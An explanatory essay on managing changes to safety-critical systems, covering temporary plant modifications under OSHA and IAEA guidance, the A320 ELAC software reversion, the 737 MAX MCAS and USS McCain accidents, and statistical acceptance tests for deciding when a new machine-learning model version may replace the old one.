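Even a temporary change, such as the Flixborough bypass, justifies this work. OSHA's guidance warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody controls them.

OSHA and the IAEA both want temporary changes to go through the ordinary procedure with a time limit, but neither specifies a maximum number of days. The IAEA's examples include bypass pipes, altered shut-off points and disabled interlocks. The guide recommends that a plant:

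- tell the shift crews about any resulting restrictions before the change takes effect;
- mark the change on drawings and procedures;
- report on its temporary changes to the plant manager, typically every month.

If a temporary change outlasts its agreed period, somebody must justify the extension and set a new limit. Reviewers of any new proposal should also consider how it would interact with the temporary changes already in place. Disabling an interlock may be safe on its own but dangerous while a backup pump is out of use.

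The IAEA's guide has a faster route for changes that staff must make immediately to protect people or important equipment. The responsible manager can approve such a change verbally, and the plant then reviews it through the normal process as soon as possible. The guide also says that a modification shouldn't go ahead without a safety assessment, even when it is urgent. A plant can follow both rules if the manager makes a quick assessment before approving the change and the full review follows. But "as soon as possible" is a weak deadline, because a busy plant can keep postponing the review.

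OSHA's standard has no emergency exception of this kind for changes.

### The A320 flight computers

In November 2025, aviation regulators had to deal with a software fault in aircraft that were in passenger service. An Airbus A320 had briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed engaged, and the aircraft lost a little altitude before continuing normally. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), attributed the event to a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. The ELAC moves the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. In the worst case, an uncommanded movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

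Airbus issued the alert on 28 November and told airlines to return the affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight. Regulators in Europe and the United States made the instruction mandatory the same day. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. The American rule, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft of these types on the US register might need the work, which would take three work-hours per aircraft.

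Mechanics could load the old software directly on many aircraft, but had to replace the computers on others. Airbus told them to read back the part number afterwards, because they can't identify the software by looking at the computer. *A320 Family Aircraft configuration*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine, explains that mechanics who installed the wrong version in the past had overlooked this check. The check serves the same purpose as the controls engineer's signature at the resin plant.

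The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) skipped the usual public consultation because of the danger and invited comments afterwards, until 19 February 2026. The EU's regulator, EASA, also consulted the public later, in April, before replacing its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Both regulators let airlines fly an aircraft without passengers up to three times to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

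Neither directive requires crew training before flight, although regulators can require it, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX. But when the aircraft returned to L103+, pilots lost safety functions that, according to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), L104 had added to help prevent loss of control. One of them works in alternate law, a fallback mode that the flight controls enter after certain failures and in which pilots lose some automatic protections. If a pilot pulls the nose up too far with the flaps retracted, this function limits the angle and so delays a possible stall. L104 also kept certain protections available after the failure of both yaw dampers, which reduce the aircraft's side-to-side swing.

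Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, which covers a package of upgrades that includes both functions, concludes that crews need either self-instruction or aided instruction to become familiar with the package. If pilots need to learn about a new protection, they presumably also need to know when it is removed. The configuration article similarly warns that pilots of aircraft with outdated ELAC software may count on an improvement that the aircraft lacks.

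Airbus planned to tell pilots through a notice on flight operations, which its alert promised by 5 December, and through revised flight documents, due within a month of an airline reporting the work complete. EASA dates the first version of the notice 29 November, so an aircraft that mechanics had modified on the evening of the 28th could have flown before the notice existed. The directives don't show when individual pilots read it. EASA's July directive gave airlines until 29 July 2026, eight months after the original order, to amend their flight manuals in line with the notice, though many may have done so earlier.

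Going back to a known version is still easier to justify than introducing a new one. Airbus had found that older versions such as L103+ were not vulnerable to the fault. Many pilots had already flown with L103+, and airlines with mixed fleets may have been using both versions in the same week. The missing functions also matter only in rare situations, so few pilots would have formed habits around them.

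The case is weaker for a pilot who qualified after her airline had moved to L104, because she has never flown with the old version. Someone who has flown both may also misremember which aircraft has which version. Because the failures are rare, a pilot might discover the difference during an emergency, when she has the least time to think about it. The IAEA's guide addresses this problem at nuclear plants by recommending that staff be told when a temporary modification is removed as well as when it is installed. For the A320, a short notice before a pilot's first flight on the restored software would have been enough for most crews, and requiring every pilot to attend a course would have been hard to defend.

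The FAA had handled an earlier ELAC fault in the opposite order. In 2001, it required airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for landing in certain gusty winds and turbulence. It later required them to replace the computers, under a 2003 rule that it estimated would affect about 350 American aircraft. Pilots could reduce the risk from that fault by landing differently. It's hard to see what a pilot could have done in advance about the sudden elevator movement in 2025, so the software had to change first.

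### When training would delay the fix

Training first is a sensible rule for an optional improvement, but it can increase the risk of an accident when the change repairs a dangerous fault. Suppose the fault has a 4 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident each day, the repaired system run by untrained operators has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and training everyone takes ten days. Over those ten days, the chance of an accident is about 40 in 100,000 if the faulty system keeps running and about 10 in 100,000 if the repair goes in first. If the two daily risks were reversed, training first would be safer.

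Stopping the system for ten days avoids both risks and is essentially OSHA's answer. A plant already has emergency shutdown procedures, so its operators can stop without getting a change approved. The standard also lets a plant run with defective equipment for a time if it takes the measures necessary to assure safe operation. Stopping and starting a chemical process can be dangerous, but much of the cost of waiting is lost production, which the company bears.

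A nuclear plant can still face urgent decisions after shutting down, because the fuel continues to give off heat and needs cooling. If a cooling pump fails, the staff may have to improvise a connection within the hour. The IAEA's verbal approval is meant for such cases, and it postpones part of the review.

Aircraft are safe on the ground, so the regulators could have kept the A320s there until every crew had trained. Instead, they banned flights with the faulty software and let airlines resume service once it was removed. Neither directive discusses crew training, so the regulators' reasons for not requiring it are unknown. Not requiring training looks reasonable because the fix restored a version that had already been used in service. The decision would have been much harder to defend if the urgent fix had been a new program that responded to the pilots' commands in an unfamiliar way.

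The objection is much weaker when applied to telling the operators. Writing a paragraph describing the change takes less time than the three hours of maintenance on each A320, and a dispatcher can send it to the crew while the mechanics work. An emergency may be a good reason to postpone a training course, but it is rarely a good reason not to tell the people in charge of the system that it has changed.

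| Regime | Who authorises restart | Must operators be told? | Must they be trained? | What emergencies allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants (OSHA standard) | The employer, through the people its procedure names | Yes, before start-up | Yes, before start-up | No exception for changes; the plant can shut down, or run defective equipment with safeguards |
| Nuclear plants (IAEA guide) | Plant management, after the safety committee's review | Yes; for temporary changes, before they take effect | Yes, as part of preparing for operation | Verbal approval for immediate needs, with normal review as soon as possible |
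| A320 software reversion (EASA and FAA directives) | Regulators set the condition and airlines carry out the work | Not as a condition of flight; EASA later set a deadline for amending flight manuals | No | Public consultation after the order; up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site |

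## Two systems changed without adequate operator training

Boeing and the US Navy each put a modified control system into service before the people operating it had learned how it worked. Three accidents followed, two in the air and one at sea, killing 356 people. Training might have prevented some of these deaths, which supports chemical plants' rule of training operators before restart. But both systems also had faults that even a well-trained crew might not overcome.

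### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines, which are larger than those of the previous generation, made the aircraft less stable in some situations. Boeing therefore added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose pointed too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

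MCAS used a reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle grew too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot gave no command and saw no warning light. Boeing had considered an indicator light and rejected it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

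Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, fast turns that airline pilots almost never fly. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the air pushes less hard on the tail, so it let MCAS tilt the stabiliser further each time. This made a mistaken activation far more dangerous, because it could happen soon after take-off, close to the ground. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, pause after the pilot corrected it, and then push again.

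### How pilots came not to know about it

In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and training. It argued that the function worked only far outside normal flight and that pilots wouldn't notice it. The FAA agreed, but the staff responsible for pilot training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. Indonesian investigators of the first crash later stated that neither the flight manual nor crew training included information about MCAS (PBS, *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*).

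The same FAA staff decide how much training a pilot needs to move from one version of an aircraft to the next. Training levels run from A, which is reading, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing had made it a design objective for the MAX to need only level B training, which a pilot can complete with a computer course. The FAA approved that level, so an experienced 737 pilot could qualify on the MAX without simulator training.

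Boeing's safety case depended on pilots to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned, even though Boeing had decided not to tell them about it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's assumption about how pilots unfamiliar with MCAS would cope with a malfunction among the faulty assumptions the committee identified.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots kept pulling it up until they lost control. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

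A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They had never heard of MCAS, but they stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Their flight suggests that a good briefing might have saved flight 610, since the remedy was two switches within the pilots' reach. It doesn't prove this, because the earlier crew also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who had time to watch while the other two flew. Creedy notes that the Indonesian report also faulted the airline's maintenance and the pilots' errors.

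After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for a stabiliser that moves on its own. The order didn't mention MCAS, but Boeing described the function in a message to airlines a few days later. This gave MAX pilots some notice of MCAS, but they still had no practice with it.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of sensor failure after taking off from Addis Ababa. The crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

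This second crash is the best evidence that telling operators about a change can leave them unprepared for it. The instructions named the right switches, but a pilot also had to recognise the fault among several alarms, control the speed, and use the switches before the aircraft was too far out of trim. Simulator practice might have given the crew a better chance, but even that is uncertain. The House Committee describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to react to an MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic.

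A better design would probably have prevented both crashes, regardless of what the pilots knew. Each crash began with a bad reading from one sensor. If MCAS had compared the two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, it would not have pushed the nose down.

Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The House Committee took this as proof that the rules were flawed, since two compliant aircraft had crashed in under five months.

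### What had to happen before the MAX flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, but an airline still could not put an aircraft back into service until it had met conditions on both the machine and the crew. FAA (2020) describes the changes in its summary of the review:

- **Software.** The new flight-control software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. New display software warns the crew when the sensors disagree, an alert that had not been working on most MAX aircraft.
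- **Wiring.** Mechanics had to separate wires that lead to the stabiliser motor, so that a short circuit could not drive the stabiliser by itself.
- **Manuals.** Airlines had to add revised emergency procedures to the flight manual, including the one for a stabiliser that moves on its own.
- **Training.** Pilots had to practise in a simulator, including on MCAS, a runaway stabiliser and the hand wheel that had defeated the Ethiopian crew.

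Airlines also had to test the sensors and fly each stored aircraft without passengers before using it. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency reviewed every US airline's training programme and inspected each newly built MAX.

Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had spent nine days jointly evaluating the proposed training, as FAA (2020) announced that October. The FAA then invited comments on the draft. This was a much stricter check than the one for the A320s in 2025, whose pilots returned to software that had already been in service. MAX pilots were getting software that had never flown with passengers, in an aircraft whose emergency procedures had already failed one crew.

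The regulators had reason to review more than the part that had failed. The wiring, for example, had caused neither crash, but it was changed because a short circuit could have produced a similar emergency.

### The destroyer's touch screens

In 2016 the US Navy replaced the traditional steering controls on the destroyer USS John S. McCain with touch screens, part of the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System made by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues report in an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica that the Navy wanted to run its ships with fewer people. A bridge that could hold a dozen or more sailors would need as few as three to navigate.

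A sailor at the helm, the main steering station, could control the ship's direction and speed. The captain could also split the work by moving speed control to the lee helm, a second station beside the helm. Sailors in the stern had a third station, aft steering, for emergencies.

In the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved from one station to another only after sailors at both had pressed a button. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without the other's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

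The McCain's captain often used backup mode because he distrusted the automation. It had issued 63 alerts in August 2017, most of them about the steering, and most were quickly fixed. He thought backup mode gave him more direct control but did not realise that it removed a safeguard. At 4:36 a.m. on 21 August, as the ship approached the crowded Singapore Strait, he ordered the crew to switch to backup mode.

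About 45 minutes later he saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control speed at once, and told the crew to move the speed control to the lee helm. The table lists the crew's misreadings from then on. Its times come from Miller and colleagues and from Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018).

| Time | What happened | What the crew believed |
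|---|---|---|
| About 5:20 | The crew began moving speed control to the lee helm, and steering moved there too | The helmsman still had the steering |
| 5:20:39 | The helmsman turned his wheel without effect and reported a loss of steering | The steering had failed |
| About 5:22 | The captain ordered a lower speed, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller | Both propellers were slowing |
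| 5:23:01 | Aft steering took control with its emergency button, and a sailor on the bridge pressed the button there and took it back | The bridge button would send control aft |

The crew in aft steering regained control at 5:23:27. Thirty-one seconds later, the tanker Alnic MC struck the destroyer's left side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The steering had worked throughout. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* explains that the helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to keep the ship on course. When steering control moved to the lee helm, the rudder centred itself and the ship began drifting left. The crew then slowed only the left propeller, which turned the ship more sharply left, and the right propeller stayed at 20 knots for another 68 seconds.

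### How little the crew had learned

The helmsman had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship by himself only six times. Some of the others on the bridge came from the USS Antietam, which had a different steering system. They had no training specific to the McCain. One of them, who was supervising the helmsman, told investigators that colleagues "just kind of went through it a little bit" with him.

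The chief petty officer in charge of their training had received 30 minutes to an hour of instruction on the system. He had cleared the sailors from the Antietam based on their earlier qualifications, because the ship was busy and needed them. According to the Singapore report, which cites the Navy, the most senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between the consoles.

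Reading the instructions would not have helped the sailors much, because the manual on board was three years out of date, even though the ship had carried the new system for only about a year, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to move control between stations. The Navy's investigators found that the system had known vulnerabilities that nobody had clearly communicated to the sailors using it, so their notice lag lasted from the installation until after the collision.

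### What better briefing would have changed on the bridge

Pressing the emergency button gives control to the station where the sailor presses it, but many of the crew thought that it sent control to the stern. In a finding that PassageMaker reproduces, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew would have regained the steering, and would likely have avoided the collision, if someone had pressed the button on the bridge when the helmsman first reported the problem. A short demonstration could have taught every sailor what the button did.

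Using it at the right moment would also have taken practice. The crew had three minutes and 19 seconds, in the dark, and the NTSB found several of them acutely fatigued. Months of false alarms had also made a real steering failure easy to believe. Singapore's investigators noted that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed.

The case for training is weaker for the propellers. Sailors normally linked the two throttles so that moving one moved both, but transferring the speed control broke the link. The lee helmsman told investigators he remembered ticking the box to restore it, but the ship's logs show that the throttles stayed separate. If he remembered correctly, he knew how to relink the throttles but didn't notice that it hadn't worked, so a course on throttle controls might not have helped him.

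With two physical levers, he could have felt that he was moving only one. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's view that mechanical throttles give an operator "immediate and tactile feedback". The screens also didn't show clearly which station had the steering. Each sailor had only a small box of green text to go by, in type a little larger than ordinary document print.

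The NTSB found that this design had made the operators' errors more likely. But the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Its probable cause statement lists backup mode as a contributing factor and does not mention the touch screens.

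Some evidence supports putting oversight first. Two months earlier, another destroyer from the same fleet, the USS Fitzgerald, had collided with a cargo ship and lost seven sailors. The Fitzgerald did not have the new system. The Navy evidently had problems with fatigue and seamanship that changing the screens would not have solved.

Still, a design that dropped the two-button safeguard only in a declared emergency would probably have stopped the steering from moving unnoticed. Better training would have helped the crew recover after it moved.

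### What the Navy changed

The Navy kept the system. It first issued new instructions to all its destroyers, warning crews that control could move between stations by accident and telling captains to have one sailor steer while another controlled the speed. The McCain's captain had ordered this same arrangement, but his crew had hardly practised the transfer. About a year later, the Navy told captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

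The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted destroyers to use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, and sailors to show they could operate every function before standing watch. It also asked the Navy to follow an industry standard for designing controls around the people who use them.

Changing the hardware took longer. Naval Technology reported that a Navy survey found most sailors wanted mechanical controls back. In August 2019, two years after the collision, the Navy was planning to install physical throttles on all its destroyers with this system. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) said the first installation was due in summer 2020. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy expected to take seven years to fit throttles and simpler screens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones.

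### When training excuses a bad design

Some critics argue that a training requirement lets an organisation keep equipment it ought to fix. If investigators report that the crew lacked training, the crew and their instructors take the blame, and the designers can carry on as before.

In 2014 Navy officials found that one component of the navigation system used on the McCain malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships. As a workaround, they told sailors to delete ships from the display before the total got that high. After the collision, the Navy charged the McCain's captain with homicide but later dropped the charge. He and the chief petty officer both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences when Miller and colleagues published. Paradies (2017), whose company sells methods for investigating accidents,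 complained that the Navy's report did not even name the design of the controls as a human-factors problem.

Boeing relied on pilots in a similar and arguably worse way, because it counted their expected response as a safeguard but left MCAS out of their training.

But crews have to work with the equipment they have. The first new throttles were not due until nearly three years after the collision, and sailors kept using the touch screens in the meantime. Refusing to train them in order to keep up pressure for a better design would have put them in more danger. A redesign also requires training, since sailors who learned on touch screens must learn the new throttles. The Navy's spokesman, Commander Clay Doss, told Miller and colleagues that "there was no single cause".

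Both positions can be right if organisations have to show that training works before relying on it as a safeguard. They could do this by showing that ordinary, tired operators catch the fault in the time available. If a test pilot needs ten seconds and the aircraft may be lost by then, the maker should change the design. Training is a reasonable protection when a sailor can restore the steering with one button and better controls are on the way. The organisation would also need to set a date for installing those controls, as with any other temporary measure.

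### The incentive to call a change minor

If a change requires expensive training, the manufacturer can save money by persuading everyone that the change is small. Boeing had an unusually clear incentive to do this. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model, which would come to $200 million on an order of 200 aircraft. Other airlines also wanted to avoid the cost of taking pilots off their routes for training.

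The House Committee describes a plan inside Boeing to play down MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training, and they proposed describing it as a revision of an existing function. A Boeing technical pilot later wrote about a simulator training requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". In 2017, the year before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, Boeing talked the airline out of giving its pilots simulator training for the MAX.

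Boeing changed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. By then the aircraft had been grounded for ten months, which had cost Boeing far more than the discounts it had been trying to avoid.

This incentive not only reduced the training but also gave Boeing a reason not to tell pilots about MCAS. A full description in the manual would have cost Boeing almost nothing to write, but it might have led the FAA to ask whether pilots needed to practise with the system. Simulator training alone might not have made up for the missing notice, because instructors can't rehearse the failure of a function they don't know about.

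Dropping the training requirement would remove both a protection and an incentive that can be useful, since makers can legitimately avoid retraining pilots by building an aircraft that behaves like the old one. A pilot who flies both versions in the same week is safer if the controls respond alike. The incentive causes problems when a maker can also avoid retraining with an aircraft that only appears to behave like the old one, and the difference emerges when a sensor fails.

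One remedy is to separate the duty to describe changes from the duty to train operators. A regulator could require the maker to describe every change to a control function, whether or not it affects training, and punish omissions even if the change proves harmless. The evaluators could order training after reading the description, so the maker would still have some reason to make the change sound minor.

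Contracts can also shift the cost of retraining. If the supplier of the hospital's sepsis system has to pay to retrain the nurses after every major update, it will be tempted to call its updates minor. If the hospital pays instead, its managers will be tempted to do the same. A fixed yearly payment for training, due whether or not there is a major update, would leave neither side much to gain from calling an update minor.

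A more direct check is to test the changed system with operators who know only the old version. The regulator, or someone else with no stake in the result, would choose the failures and run them without warning. If most of the operators cope, the maker has evidence that the change is minor. The choice of failures matters a great deal, because a trial of the MAX that never included a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could have gone well.

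## Testing whether a new AI version may replace the old one

Before replacing a model, an AI developer can run the old and new versions on the same examples and compare their scores. An acceptance test is the rule for deciding from those scores whether the new version may replace the old one.

The simplest rule is to accept the new version if it scores higher than the current one on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training). *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) calls this the naive rule. It works badly when the developer picks the candidate with the highest validation score out of many, then uses the same score to decide whether it beats the current model.

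### Why the winning candidate looks better than it is

Suppose a developer tests two candidates, neither better than the current model. Depending on which examples happen to be in the validation data, each candidate scores one point above or one point below the current model, with equal chance. In three of the four combinations, at least one candidate shows a gain. The developer always picks the candidate with the higher score, so the winner's average gain is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4, or half a point, although its true gain is zero. With ten candidates, at least one shows a gain in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

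In general, if G₁ to Gₙ are the measured gains of n candidates, and E is the average over all the validation sets the developer might have drawn:

E[max(G₁, …, Gₙ)] ≥ max(E[G₁], …, E[Gₙ])

The left side is the average gain the developer sees in the winner, which is 0.5 in the example. The right side is the true gain of the best candidate, which is 0. Statisticians call this kind of inflation "selection bias". Judging the winner on fresh examples removes it, because luck on one set of examples doesn't carry over to another.

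A formal statistical test can still let a harmful model through if the developer tests many candidates. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the permitted limit. They gave each one a test that a harmful model should pass at most 5% of the time. Releasing any candidate that passed put a harmful model into service in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the 5% among the 100 candidates, the figure fell to 3.0%.

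### The BRIDGE test

BRIDGE is an acceptance test designed to block false improvements, which are accepted updates that turn out to be no better than the current model on fresh data. Sunaryono counts a tie as false, because replacing a working model has costs and risks of its own. In the standard set-up, the test has three steps:

1. Divide 1,800 labelled examples into three groups of 600. Choose the best candidate on two groups and judge it on the third, then rotate until every group has served once for judging.
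2. Pool the results and resample them at random 20,000 times, a technique called bootstrapping, to see how much the gain varies. Take the gain that 95% of the resamples exceed as a cautious estimate.
3. Accept the update only if the cautious estimate is above a margin of 0.5 points.

For example, an update with an average gain of 1.5 points and a cautious estimate of 0.3 would fail. If its results were more consistent, the same average gain could give a cautious estimate of 0.8, and the update would pass.

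Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with the naive rule on five datasets. For each dataset, he tested the accepted updates on examples he had set aside, which neither rule could use. He usually scored them by weighted F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the clinical tasks he used net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms.

| Data | Decisions | Accepted updates that were false, naive rule | Accepted updates that were false, BRIDGE |
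|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 1,100 | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 1,400 | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks, from past records | 2,400 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 3,700 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further new datasets | 1,280 | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Small gains were the least trustworthy. When the validation score rose by 0.5 points or less, 38% to 64% of the updates that the naive rule accepted were false, depending on the collection. When it rose by more than 2 points, at most 4% were false. A developer who ships a long series of half-point gains may therefore be making little progress.

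Selection bias was only part of the problem. On the 11 new datasets, requiring the cautious estimate to be above zero cut the false share from 19.1% to 7.0% by itself. The margin alone cut it to 10.2%, and using separate data for choosing and judging cut it to 10.8% by itself. When the cautious estimate and the margin were already required, separating the data lowered the share from 2.7% to 1.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

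Keeping separate data matters more when a developer compares many candidates. On 11 of the further datasets, Sunaryono increased the number of candidates from 173 to 11,249. The false share rose from 3.4% to 9.2% without separate data and from 1.2% to 3.4% with it. A developer who tunes a model by automatically trying thousands of settings therefore has the most reason to keep some data back.

BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. In every 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the naive rule accepted about 60 updates whose true gain exceeded the margin, and BRIDGE accepted about 25. Delaying a cosmetic improvement does little harm, but the delay matters more if the current model is losing accuracy and the update would restore it.

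A developer can get similar protection more simply by reserving a third of the labelled data, using the rest to choose a candidate, and testing that candidate once on the reserved third. On the new datasets, 1.3% of the updates accepted this way were false, though the method accepted only about half as many updates as BRIDGE. The large improvement over the naive rule is therefore good evidence for careful testing in general, but much weaker evidence for BRIDGE itself.

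The clinical result needs the most caution. Every false improvement that the naive rule accepted came from two health surveys. When Sunaryono compared the rules across the six data sources instead of the 12 tasks, the difference between them was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.17). The run was also a second attempt, after an earlier one with a different score had failed his own pass criterion. The result also depended on the score used. Under balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients, only 0.3% of the naive rule's acceptances were false.

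The paper is an October 2026 preprint by a single author and has not been peer reviewed. It covers models that work on tables of data, not language models, and nobody used the test to control a live system.

### How repeated approvals cause bio-creep

An acceptance test that works well for a single update can still let a model get worse over many updates. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in software that learns from patient data.

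Part of the decline comes from the permitted losses adding up, as they did for the sepsis system when each update missed eight more cases. The rest comes from testing mistakes. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates and a company proposes 20 harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

Feng and colleagues simulated a company whose updates each traded one kind of accuracy for another. The first lowered sensitivity, the share of sick patients detected, by 2.5 points and raised specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared, by 1.25. The next lowered specificity by 2.5 points and raised sensitivity by 1.25, and later updates continued to alternate. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. Every update qualified because it was tested only against the latest approved version, even though eight of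 them would lower both measures by five points.

Testing against the first approved version prevents this decline but allows later improvements to be lost. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing each model only with the first version worked about as badly as approving everything, because a model could lose most of its later improvement and still beat the original. This would also be hard on overseers, since a nurse who had worked for two years with a much improved system would get a worse one that was recorded as having passed.

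Feng and colleagues propose testing each candidate against every version approved so far and limiting errors across the whole series. One of their policies keeps the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of this allowance, which the company regains when the test drops out of the window. Another policy lets the company earn extra allowance by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Approvals alone don't earn any, because a company could accumulate approvals by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

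These guarantees assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng, who led the earlier study, concedes in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) that this is unlikely over long periods. Her later method uses monitoring data to learn how readily to approve updates, and it can have the system withhold a prediction. In simulations and on real datasets, it approved good updates quickly when the data were stable and withheld predictions more often when performance kept dropping. Clinicians must handle the cases that get no prediction, so the method protects patients only if a clinician is free to do so.

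### Checking each group of cases

A model's average score can rise while its predictions get worse for some people. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used the records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model that predicted which patients would need admission to hospital. The update improved the predictions overall, but patients who had no results yet dropped in the ranking as others' scores rose.

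The researchers put the riskiest 20% of visits on an alert list. The list included 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results after the update, compared with 18.8% when the researchers retrained the model on the old kinds of data. The same happened with records from a second hospital. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the loss with almost no downside, but a team would know it needed this fix only if it checked the patients without results separately.

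Zhang and colleagues propose testing such groups, which they call slices. The developer names the slices in advance and sets the largest loss it will tolerate in each. It then picks one candidate and tests it against the current model on the same fresh examples. If the candidate fails on any slice, the current model stays in service. A repaired candidate normally needs new test data.

An update's chance of release depends heavily on what the data must show. Some release rules block an update only if the data prove harm, while Zhang and colleagues' test requires the data to show that any loss is within a set limit. In one of their calculations, a candidate is 20 points worse than the current model, the limit is a loss of 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. A rule that requires proof of harm releases this candidate 56% of the time because the data are so noisy,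 while one that requires proof of safety releases it less than once in 1,000 times. Under the first rule, a developer can improve a bad update's chances by testing it less, since harm is harder to prove with less data.

Simulations gave the same result. With 32 slices of 512 examples and a loss just beyond the limit in one slice, the rule that required proof of harm to block a release approved the candidate in 99.7% of trials, while the rule that required proof of safety to allow one approved it in 2.6%. Adding slices doesn't weaken the second rule, because a harmful candidate must still pass the test on the slice it damages, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

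The method needs a lot of data. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits, it kept the old network in every run, even after further training had raised average accuracy. They had about 36 test examples of each digit and allowed a loss of 3 points. With their general formula and a 5% error rate, 36 examples give a margin of error of about 41 points. A new network that scored the same as the old one would need about 6,700 examples of each digit to pass. Other valid tests can need fewer examples, but a hospital that sees 40 patients a year with a rare condition would still struggle to certify any update for those patients.

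Keeping the current model can also be unsafe. The method measures every loss against the current model, so that model passes by definition, even if it already misses patients it used to detect. A hospital using the method would need a separate check on the current model and a plan in case both it and the update fail.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, partly addresses the shortage of data. When the two versions give the same answer to a case, they are either both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. A developer can therefore run both on live cases and pay experts to label only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 8 cases in 1,000, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. An update with a 1-point limit on that difference then needs no labels, once the developer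 has seen enough cases to be confident of the disagreement rate.

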